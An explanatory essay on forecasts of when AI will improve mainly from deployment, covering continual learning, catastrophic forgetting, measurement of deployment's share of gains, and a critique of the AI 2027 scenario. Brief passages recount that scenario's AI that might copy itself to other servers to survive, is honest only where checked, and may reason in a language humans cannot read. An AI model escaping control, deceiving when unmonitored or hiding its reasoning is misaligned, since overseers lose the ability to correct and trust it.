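# When will AI improve mainly by learning from its own work? The forecasts and how to judge them

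## How AI models improve now, and what learning from deployment would change

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, gain most of their ability before the public uses them. A company trains a model for months, tests it and releases it. The model then stays the same until the company replaces it with a new version. Deployment is the period in which customers, or the company's own staff, use the model. Some forecasters expect models to start improving mainly from the work they do in deployment, and their dates for this change range from the end of 2026 to the mid-2030s.

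### From pretraining to release

A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. After many adjustments, the weights hold everything the model has learned.

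Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large amount of text, and often images and audio as well. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), the highest band on the disclosure form.

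Developers then train this base model further, partly on examples by human experts and people's ratings of the model's answers. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks matters most for the forecasts. This is training by trial and error where a program can check the result. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, usually many times, and the program compares each answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make whatever led to the successful attempts more likely. Since no person has to mark the work, a company can repeat the cycle as often as its computing budget allows.

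According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Almost all of this training and computation still takes place in the company's own data centres or within a single session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the new generation released in September 2026 to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, so it did not develop from an older model through use.

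Before releasing a model, the company freezes its weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and argues that freezing the weights matters more than people notice. If the weights stay fixed, customers get the same model that testers examined, and the test results hold until the next version.

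Developers have other reasons to freeze a model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that hostile users could teach a model bad behaviour if every chat altered it. Sharing weights also saves money, because one set can serve a large batch of users at the same time, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that giving each user a separately changing copy would destroy that saving. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls learning after deployment a trust problem, since a company would need good answers on privacy, deliberate data poisoning and how to undo a bad update.

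### What a session teaches, and why it does not last

A frozen model can still adapt while someone is using it. Its output depends on all the text it is given, so a few examples of an unfamiliar notation or a client's preferred style change what it produces next. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It is limited by the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds roughly a 300-page book, and several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens.

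Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI and has tried using models to help produce it, describes writing an essay with a model passage by passage. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. He then rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model the result, and its next suggestions were good. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his taste.

The obvious remedy would be to train the model a little on each day's work. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. Suppose a network predicts café bills using two weights, one for the price of a coffee and one for the price of a sandwich, both starting at zero. It first trains on an order of one coffee and one sandwich, which costs 10. Because each item appears once, training raises both weights equally, to 5. The network then trains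 on an order of one coffee, which costs 2. This lowers the coffee weight to 2 but leaves the sandwich weight at 5, because the order had no sandwich. The network now predicts 7 for the first order, which it previously got right. Weights of 2 and 8 would fit both examples, and alternating between the examples moves the network towards them, but training on the second alone does not.

Large models have the same problem on a vast scale, because each weight contributes to many skills. Researchers first observed the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it gets worse as language models grow. It is still a central problem, and *Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls it a critical limitation of current pretraining methods. Mixing old material with the new, as in the café, reduces the damage, but this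 is easier in an occasional, carefully prepared training run than during a customer's session. Companies also keep models current through further fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model) without repeating pretraining, so Transformer goes too far in writing that updating a model requires retraining it on everything it already learned.

### Three things that people call learning on the job

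People who say an AI learns on the job may mean note-taking, training on pooled usage data, or continuous updating of its weights. These methods differ in what changes, how soon, and for whom.

AI systems already take notes routinely. A chatbot stores a summary of past conversations and loads it into the context window when a new one starts. A coding agent, meaning a model that writes and runs code with little supervision, reads a file of project instructions at the start of each session. When a long session fills the window, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Other systems search a database and copy the relevant passages into the window. None of this changes the weights. Transformer compares such models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

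Notes take effect at once, they can be specific to one person or firm, and anyone can read and correct them. An operator can delete a harmful document from the database, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Patel doubts that written notes can pass on enough of what a model learns. He compares the process to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away, and giving written instructions to the next student, who tries to play Charlie Parker cold. He also reports that a coding agent undid an improvement it had worked out with him because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. That is one user's experience with the models of mid-2025, and better summaries would solve the problem. *When Memories Get Good* expects notes to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, since the leading companies already train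 their models to write summaries that help them continue their work. The saxophone argument is harder to answer this way, because it concerns skills that even a more capable writer may be unable to put into words.

Pooling usage data does change the weights, but with a delay, because the company collects data from many people's sessions and trains a later version on it. Under its *Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, and it then keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. Someone who corrects the model in March sees no benefit until a new version comes out, and that version reflects everybody's corrections. Since companies already do this, a forecaster who means pooling is predicting how much of each new model's improvement will come from such data.

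The delay between a model's use and its next update can be short. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor updates its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, several times a day. Tab is a narrow product with an unusually clear signal, because the programmer either accepts a suggestion or does not. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a human brain does.

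In continuous updating, a model's weights change while people are using it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, whose weights shift each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, CodeBot is a different model from the one the testers approved. Existing prototypes are small. Google's Titans design attaches a memory module to a language model and updates the module's weights whenever the input is surprising. A later Google design, Hope, lets different parts of the network change at different speeds. The largest versions trained from scratch had 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters (in effect, weights), respectively, against an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* finds both designs promising and expects their techniques to reach leading models before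 long. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the research behind Hope was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

Learning from deployment means improving a model's weights with data produced during its use. This includes pooling and continuous updating but not note-taking. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for a more demanding goal, in which a model keeps learning efficiently during use and retains both what it learns and its earlier abilities.

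### The central claim

The forecasts all predict that use after release will become the main source of new capability, ahead of pretraining and practice in the laboratory. Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, make the best-known related argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that high-quality human data is running out, that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond them, and that "experience will become the dominant medium of improvement".

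Silver and Sutton's claim is broader than the one about deployment, because much of what they count as experience comes before a model's release. Their leading example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This kind of practice on verifiable tasks needs no customers, so Silver and Sutton could be right about experience even if deployment contributes little.

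AlphaProof's practice differs from ordinary work because a program can check its proofs. An agent that drafts a proposal for a client produces plenty of data, but no program can check whether the proposal was good. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from users' refinements, calls this the absence of an automatic oracle. Silver and Sutton argue that the world is full of measurable results. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and a language tutor from exam scores, with the user's feedback guiding which signals count. This is plausible for heart rates and exams, but less so for the client's proposal, where the result may come months later and depend on many other things. A good deal of office work is more like the proposal than the exam.

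People care about the date because copies of a model, unlike human workers, could share what each of them learns. Patel thinks a model that did this across the whole economy might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even if nobody improved its algorithms further. The test results that safety testers and regulators rely on would also go out of date as the model changed, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that many alignment methods assume a single fixed model.

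### How to judge a forecast

Specialists disagree about most of this. In *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, a small survey that its organisers describe as low-effort, only three of 18 numerical questions drew answers that were all on the same side of the midpoint. Readers therefore can't rely on a date agreed by experts and need to examine each forecast separately.

Comparing these forecasts starts with the event each forecaster has in mind. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". Patel gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. Excellent note-taking by an AI might fulfill Douglas's prediction while Patel's milestone remained years away, so the six-year gap between their dates is only partly due to disagreement. Once the definitions match, the dates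 can be compared. The forecaster's position then matters too, because people inside the labs know unpublished results but also have a product to promote.

Each date also depends on testable assumptions about whether notes will be enough, whether a usable training signal exists where no program can check the work, and whether new lessons can be added to the weights without losing old ones. Evidence on these points keeps coming from measurements of whether models do better with experience and from company disclosures about how often they update their models and with what data.

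Patel sees the lack of on-the-job learning as a reason to expect no transformative AI in the next few years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to his essay, expects companies to automate AI research fully before any model matches the best humans in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. If Greenblatt is right, on-the-job learning could arrive late without delaying the rest of AI progress much.

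## Defining the milestone before comparing dates

A forecast can change a lot with the wording of the question. In the small 2026 survey of specialists, one respondent gave a 40% chance that AI agents with continual learning would be widespread within three years. The same person leaned towards 65% for working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost, reliability or security problems. Two people with identical views of the technology could publish numbers that far apart if one meant prototypes and the other meant finished products.

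Forecasts of learning from deployment cover at least four events: a working prototype is built, such systems are widely deployed, an AI learns a job as well as a human does, and deployment becomes the main source of AI capability.

### Four events and their order

A working prototype is a system whose weights change because people use it, and which gets measurably better as a result. Narrow products have already reached this point. One is Composer, Cursor's agent for writing and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, updates all of the model's weights, then tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

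Wide deployment means that customers of the leading general-purpose models get this kind of learning as an ordinary feature. Cost could delay this for years after a prototype works, because it is cheaper to serve many users together from shared weights than to run a private copy for each. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that private weights might cost an individual a hundred times as much or more, while a large company could generate enough traffic to avoid the extra cost. His estimate assumes that storing what the model learns from each customer takes a full copy of the weights. If a small add-on were enough, most of the extra cost would disappear.

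Whether an AI learns a job as well as a human does depends on how much it gains from the amount of experience a new employee would get. The main-driver milestone is instead about where an AI's capability comes from. Patel describes it most directly in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. In his sketch of the end of 2027, AI improves mainly through experience of real work, and training before release matters less.

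A technique needs a prototype before anyone can deploy it widely, but otherwise these events can happen in almost any order. Deployment could become the main driver long before any AI learns like a person, because volume can make up for slow learning. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that current training is a millionth as sample-efficient as a human. That figure is loose, but taken literally, it implies that the 400 million requests Cursor's Tab model handles each day could teach it as much as 400 would teach a person. Patel's dates follow this order, since he sets his sketch of deployment as the main driver in 2027 and gives human-like learning even odds by 2032.

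Deployment could also become the main driver of improvement without any customer using a model that learns. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom imagines Anthropic collecting successful sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and adding them to the training of a new model every month. Customers would still use models with frozen weights. If those sessions supplied most of each month's improvement, AI would have reached the main-driver milestone, although nathom denies that this process is continual learning.

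The reverse is also possible. If the context window grew until it could hold six months of work, an AI employee could learn its job as well as a person while its weights stayed fixed. Everything it learned would stay with one customer, so none of it would improve the next model.

Companies' internal use of their own models complicates this. Patel's sketch contrasts experience with the training a model gets before its public release, but according to his *8 Predictions* essay, Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally since February 2026 and released it in June. Data from those four months would come from deployment, since Anthropic's staff were using the model, but would also predate its release. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research has to say whether such data counts as experience or as pre-release training, because much of that research happens inside the labs.

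### The definitions in use

Under the 2026 survey's definition, an agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it receives persistent online updates during deployment, learns new capabilities from them efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget earlier ones.

Two respondents objected that this definition seems to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes down a new skill and consults it later. The organisers then published a reworded version clarifying that an update can go to the weights, the context window, a store of memories, the tools an agent uses or the program that runs it. This answers the objection, but it also means that coding agents that keep files of project notes qualify as early continual learners. Under this definition, continual learning has already arrived in a weak form.

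The words "to the extent that" cause a further problem because they describe a matter of degree and set no point at which the milestone is reached. One respondent complained that the definition was not rigorous enough for a prediction. A forecaster could fix this by setting thresholds. For example, after 100 sessions an agent might have to make 20% fewer errors on a customer's work than a fresh copy does, while losing no more than one point on standard tests. These figures are arbitrary, but any such set would ensure that two forecasters were predicting the same event.

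Patel instead defines his 2032 milestone by comparison with a human employee. It covers any white-collar work, and his example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. This is much easier to picture than the survey's definition. It sets a period and a standard of comparison but doesn't specify how the AI learns, so an AI that relied on notes would qualify if the notes were good enough.

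It still leaves gaps that a judge would have to fill. Patel calls his own editors extremely good, and an AI might match an average editor years before it matched them. An AI might also start out skilled enough to beat the human after six months without learning anything about the channel. Comparing the experienced AI with a fresh copy of itself would separate what it learned on the job from the skill it started with.

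The phrase "any white-collar work" is far more demanding than the example of the editor. Greenblatt, replying to Patel, thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve the podcast tasks Patel had complained about, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. An AI might therefore learn the editor's job but not others. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a biologist whose recent work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that a model could easily be trained for that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and a working day contains a hundred such small judgements, so building a training process for each would not be worthwhile. By his standard, an AI has to learn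 all of them from ordinary feedback.

Prediction markets need rules that someone can apply, and these are hard to write. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* covers models in the top ten of LMArena, a public chatbot leaderboard. To qualify, a model must have a publicly available version that stores new information in its weights. The updates must happen automatically, during or after sessions, and build on one another. Stored conversations, document search, long context windows and weekly batches of fine-tuning don't count. The creator added some of these conditions after noticing that Google already let customers fine-tune Gemini models, and said they were unsure where to draw the line.

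At the other extreme, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) includes "a significant advance in continual learning". The creator will judge this by whether a model remembers facts and skills over a long period like a human. When other traders brought up a benchmark, one asked what score would count and got no answer on the page. Patel's December 2025 essay explains why a looser standard like this could produce an early "yes". He expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but human-level learning to take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and which has kept improving since.

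Three plausible systems fare very differently under these definitions:

| Definition | Agent with excellent notes and frozen weights | New model each month, trained on pooled sessions | Shared weights updated every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, as the two objectors read it | No | Barely, since updates are rare | Partly, since learning needs a lot of data |
| Survey, as reworded | Yes, to a degree | Barely | Partly |
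| Manifold's leaderboard question | No | No | Possibly, if the model has a top-ten rank |
| Patel's video editor | Yes, if it matches a human | Unlikely, since it learns no particular job | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Main driver of capability | No | Yes, if most of the gain comes from the sessions | Yes, on the same condition |

### Putting a number on "main driver"

A source of improvement is the main driver if it accounts for more of the gain in capability over a period than all other sources together. To test this, a company would train two models from the same starting point, one with deployment data and one without, and compare them:

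share = (gain with deployment data − gain without it) ÷ total gain

Suppose a company's model scores 100 on a capability index in January and 115 in December, a gain of 15 points. A second model, trained in the same way but without deployment data, reaches 109, a gain of 9. Deployment data added 6 of the 15 points, or 40%. The milestone requires more than half, so the company has not reached it. It would have if the second model had gained less than 7.5 points.

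The calculation is easy, but companies rarely publish the inputs. Cursor has come unusually close to doing so. Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test in which some users got a version of Composer trained on live use and others did not. The trained version's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Deployment data therefore helped, but we can't calculate its share of Composer's overall improvement because Cursor didn't publish a figure for that improvement in the same units. Cursor could get one by running the same test between the current Composer and last year's.

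Outside inspection has not supplied the missing evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. A careful comparison of training with and without customer data would be sensitive for the same reason.

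Even a company with full access to its own records would have to decide what "without deployment data" means. In the example, the second model was trained without that data and nothing replaced it. A real company that couldn't use its users' sessions would probably spend the money on something else, such as additional artificial tasks or more work by paid experts. If that raised the second model's gain from 9 points to 12, the share would fall from 40% to 20%. The 20% figure better reflects how much the company depends on its users, while the 40% figure better reflects how much its model learned from them.

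The sources of progress also interact. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes an experiment comparing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in a small training run and by a factor of 26 in a run 30 times larger. No single number captures how much the better design contributed, because its advantage grew with the computing power used.

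Deployment data may behave in the same way, since a stronger model can attempt harder work and learn more from it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the total gain is 15 points, that the company's other work alone would have produced 5, and that deployment data alone would have produced 4. Removing the deployment data lowers the gain by 10 points, or 67%, while removing the other work lowers it by 11 points, or 73%. Both count as the main driver, which is impossible by definition. This happens because 6 of the points appear only when the company has both, so they are counted in both shares.

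One solution is to calculate deployment data's share of the improvement in both directions. Adding deployment data alone gives 4 of the 15 points, or 27%, while removing it from the finished model loses 67% of them. A claim that deployment has become the main driver is safe only if both figures are above 50%.

Usage influences even training that uses no customer data, and this influence is harder to correct for. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, which would count as laboratory training under the formula. But Cursor chose the mix of tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product and ran them with the same tools the deployed model has. Its internal test, CursorBench, comes from its own engineers' real sessions, and the company updates it as users' habits change. A company that deleted every customer session from its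 training data would still know what its customers do. A strict measure would count that knowledge as a contribution from deployment, but measuring its effect would require a comparison model trained at a company that has never had users, and no one knows how to do that.

CursorBench also shows how much the choice of index matters. Its typical task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and describes the problem much more briefly. Cursor reports that scores on public benchmarks often correlate only loosely with usefulness in practice. Deployment data probably helps most with vague requests and large, messy projects, so its share of the improvement would look smaller on public tests than on CursorBench.

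For Composer, even the total gain is hard to measure. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, so part of any improvement comes from Moonshot's training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a profile of the later Composer 2.5, lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

### Weaker substitutes

Since nobody publishes the share, forecasters may be tempted to use the most available figure instead, which is how companies divide their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. Using press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving, which makes serving 40% of the two combined.

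These numbers measure demand for the products. OpenAI's models used half of the company's computing power while their weights were frozen, so the deployment share can be near zero even when computing power is split evenly. Patel puts the serving share at 30 to 50% and calls it a waste that so little of that computing power improves the model.

The share of training computation spent on deployment data would be a better measure, but it is also flawed. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small part of the research budget at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments, and an experiment that improves the training method makes every kind of data more useful, so its computation can't sensibly be assigned to any one kind.

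Counting training data seems more direct, because it covers what the model learned from, but the result depends heavily on the unit. If Composer's five-hour updates ran back to back at two billion tokens each, they would use about 3.5 trillion tokens a year, roughly a third of the ten trillion that Anthropic gives as a minimum for Claude Opus 5. But most of that text only records what happened in a session, and the useful feedback is in a few reactions, such as whether the user kept an edit. Tab's many requests all teach it the same narrow skill. A share of tokens would therefore exaggerate what both models learn from their users. A share of reinforcement-learning tasks would be more informative, since each task has its own feedback, but it would still count an easy bug fix and a week-long project equally.

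## Reading the AI 2027 scenario as a forecast

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) is one of the most detailed forecasts of AI that never stops learning, and it is written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four colleagues.

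AI 2027 is set in 2027 because its authors thought that was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. This often happens when something might come soon but might also take decades.

They were also more confident in the scenario up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and they thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Nearly everything in the scenario about learning happens in 2027.

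### What OpenBrain's models learn from

In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 in late 2025. "Finishes training" is already "a bit of a misnomer", because the company keeps training its models on additional data and partly retrains them to fix weaknesses.

Agent-2 goes much further. In January 2027, OpenBrain updates the model's weights every day, using data generated by the previous day's version. Much of the training data is synthetic, written by models and filtered to remove poor examples. OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project puts the cost at about $4 billion a year, for the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. Agent-2 also trains almost continuously by reinforcement learning on video games, coding problems and research tasks.

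Agent-2's training doesn't require customers. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, partly because it might be able to copy itself to other servers and survive there, and partly because the company wants it for AI research. OpenBrain's researchers do use Agent-2, and some of that work may end up in the daily training data, but the scenario doesn't specify whether it does. The training relies mainly on the kind of laboratory practice that Silver and Sutton count as experience. A company could train a model the same way while deployment contributed almost nothing to its progress.

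In July 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. The scenario describes the model's effect on jobs, apps and friendships, but again does not mention it learning from its users.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

By March 2027, three data centres full of Agent-2 copies produce training data around the clock, and two more update the weights. Thousands of copies also work as researchers, and their discoveries lead to Agent-3. One of these discoveries is a better form of iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model learns from a slower and more expensive version of itself:

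1. Start with a model, M0.
2. Amplify it by spending far more computation on each task. M0 can think for longer, use tools or run as many copies in parallel, and a checking process keeps only the best results.
3. Distil those results by training a new model, M1, to reach them directly and cheaply.
4. Amplify M1 and repeat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that M0 solves one kind of coding problem in 30% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts at each problem and a program tests them, at least one will work 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Training on the successful attempts might produce an M1 that solves 60% of these problems on the first try. M1 can then move on to harder problems. If it solves only 10% of those in one attempt, ten attempts will solve 65%, and the successful attempts become training data for the next round.

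AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned in this way, using search and games against itself as the amplification. Early versions of the method also work for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. In the scenario, by early 2027 models can judge more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough to replace the checking program.

This is a demanding assumption. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones. If 30 of every 100 attempts are good, it approves 27 good ones and 14 bad ones, so about a third of the new training data is wrong. If the work is harder and only 10 are good, it approves 9 good ones and 18 bad ones, so two thirds of the data is wrong. A judge that is good enough for easy work can therefore fail on harder work, where the model has the most to learn.

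AI 2027 includes some of this trouble in its story. Agent-3 becomes very good at producing impressive results, but it is reliably honest only where the training process can check it. Research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, is also hard to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce.

### Memory and learning efficiency

Another advance in March 2027 is a memory that stores vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of written notes. A model that reasons in text passes information forward one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, roughly as much as a single number inside the network. The model's internal vectors hold thousands of such numbers, so passing them on directly could transmit over 1,000 times more information. Some of OpenBrain's memory banks last for one task, and others store information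 for all the agents that serve a particular person, company or type of job.

A company-wide memory is the closest the scenario comes to an AI that learns a customer's business. It might also answer part of Patel's saxophone objection, since a vector could store things that are hard to put into words. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so it is a richer form of note-taking.

AI 2027's authors knew of no leading company that had put this kind of vector-based reasoning and memory into its main models, which they attributed to slower training. When a model learns from existing text, it can practise predicting many words at once because the words are already known. If each step also depends on a vector from the step before, the model has to work through the steps in order. AI 2027 forecast that the benefits would outweigh the slower training by April 2027, but accepted that AIs might instead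 develop a compressed language that people can't easily read.

By June 2027, OpenBrain no longer starts giant training runs and relies on near-continuous reinforcement learning. In September its AI researchers produce Agent-4, which is about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain but much more efficient than earlier models. Greenblatt has estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations. If the scenario's figure refers to the compute needed to learn to a human level, Agent-4 would need about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, slightly more than OpenBrain used to train its public model of late 2025.

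This figure isn't comparable to Patel's estimate of a millionth, because his is about experience and the scenario's is about computation. An AI could learn a great deal from one day at work by using an enormous amount of computation on it.

In the scenario, Agent-4 is nonetheless better at AI research than any human, so automating research does not require highly efficient learning. Agent-4 learns mostly in simulations where large groups of copies work together on long projects, and also from some real AI research.

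### Kokotajlo's even odds by the end of 2028

Two months after the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo replied to Patel's essay. He thought their only serious disagreement was about continual learning. Patel gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave it the same chance by the end of 2028 because he expects AI to automate coding first and then speed up the remaining research.

He also summarised how learning works in *AI 2027*. Every week, and later every day, the company adds another round of fine-tuning with "an increasingly high amount of on-the-job real world data". This clumsy method works in early 2027, and more elegant ones replace it around the middle of the year.

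Kokotajlo's summary gives real work a larger role than the scenario does. In the published text, Agent-2 learns mainly from synthetic data, recordings and practice tasks, and real AI research is a small part of Agent-4's training. Daily updates could therefore arrive on time while deployment's share of progress stayed close to zero. If the summary is right, that share would rise, though Kokotajlo did not predict that it would pass one half. The real work could also be OpenBrain's own research, and then customers would still play no part.

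His date also depends heavily on his forecast for coding automation. In June 2025 he expected AI to match the best human coders around early 2028 and flexible online learning to follow later that year, so a delay in the first would delay the second. His even-odds date for a similar coding milestone was late 2029 for a time, until *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. By his own argument, his learning date should have moved to about 2030 and then back. The estimate therefore adds little independent evidence about how hard continual learning is.

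### How the scenario has scored

The authors have graded their own predictions twice. For each measurable prediction, they estimated a pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) used data up to the end of 2025 and estimated a pace of roughly 0.65.

The components varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. The authors' estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was well behind the scenario, mainly because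 they had decided that the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than they first thought.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want that subject to dominate. The result for a single measure can also depend on what it is compared with. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

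Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% in August. Some of the rise may come from a change in what they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, but also some late-2025 predictions about computing power that had gone better. They called the scenario's mid-2026 section, which is about China, more of a miss, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged its AI companies' research. The section's estimates that the best Chinese models were six months behind and that China had 12% of the world's AI computing power still looked about right to them.

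None of these numbers measures how models learn. The closest thing to a grade on that is Lifland and Kokotajlo's judgment that the scenario's late-2025 line about frequent updates was correct. They noted that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably different continuations of the same base model, though this was a guess by outsiders that OpenAI had not confirmed. A reader gave the prediction a B or B-minus, because the scenario never defined "frequently" and he had imagined daily or weekly training on fresh text. One of the AI Futures Project's authors replied that continual learning happens in early 2027 in the story, so they had not predicted it for 2025.

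That reply is fair, because as of early December 2026, Agent-2's daily updates are still a month away in the scenario's timeline. Its main claims about learning can't be judged yet, and the good grades it has received so far are for other predictions.

### Moving the dates

A pace can be turned into a new date by stretching the time since publication:

new date = publication + (scenario date − publication) ÷ pace

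Lifland and colleagues did this for coding automation in a footnote, where they took January 2027 as the scenario date and 75% as the pace and got mid-2027. In the scenario, Agent-2's daily updates also start in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 28, which moves the date to August 2027. The date would be March 2027 at 90% and December 2027 at 65%.

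The project has not applied its formula to learning. The dates below are an extrapolation from its grades:

| Event in the scenario | Original date | At 90% | At 75% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily updates to Agent-2's weights | January 2027 | March 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| Distillation and amplification on subjective work, and vector memory | March 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 | March 2028 |
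| Agent-4, about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain | September 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 | December 2028 |

The last date happens to match Kokotajlo's even-odds estimate, which he reached in a different way.

These dates depend on the assumption that learning research keeps pace with benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Revenue grew faster than predicted, while SWE-bench scores rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Because the graded measures progressed at different rates, their average is a weak guide to the pace of learning research, which nobody graded. Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to ability, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, for example when a company devotes more of its computing power to customers.

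How much AI speeds up AI research is the measure closest to learning research, and it is also one of those furthest behind. In the scenario, AI researchers make the advances of March and September 2027, so those dates depend on this speed-up. In August 2026 the measure's pace was much lower than that of most others, partly because of the revised starting point. The dates in the table's second and third rows may therefore be too early. They could also be too late if the speed-up grows quickly, since monthly progress in the scenario increases through 2027.

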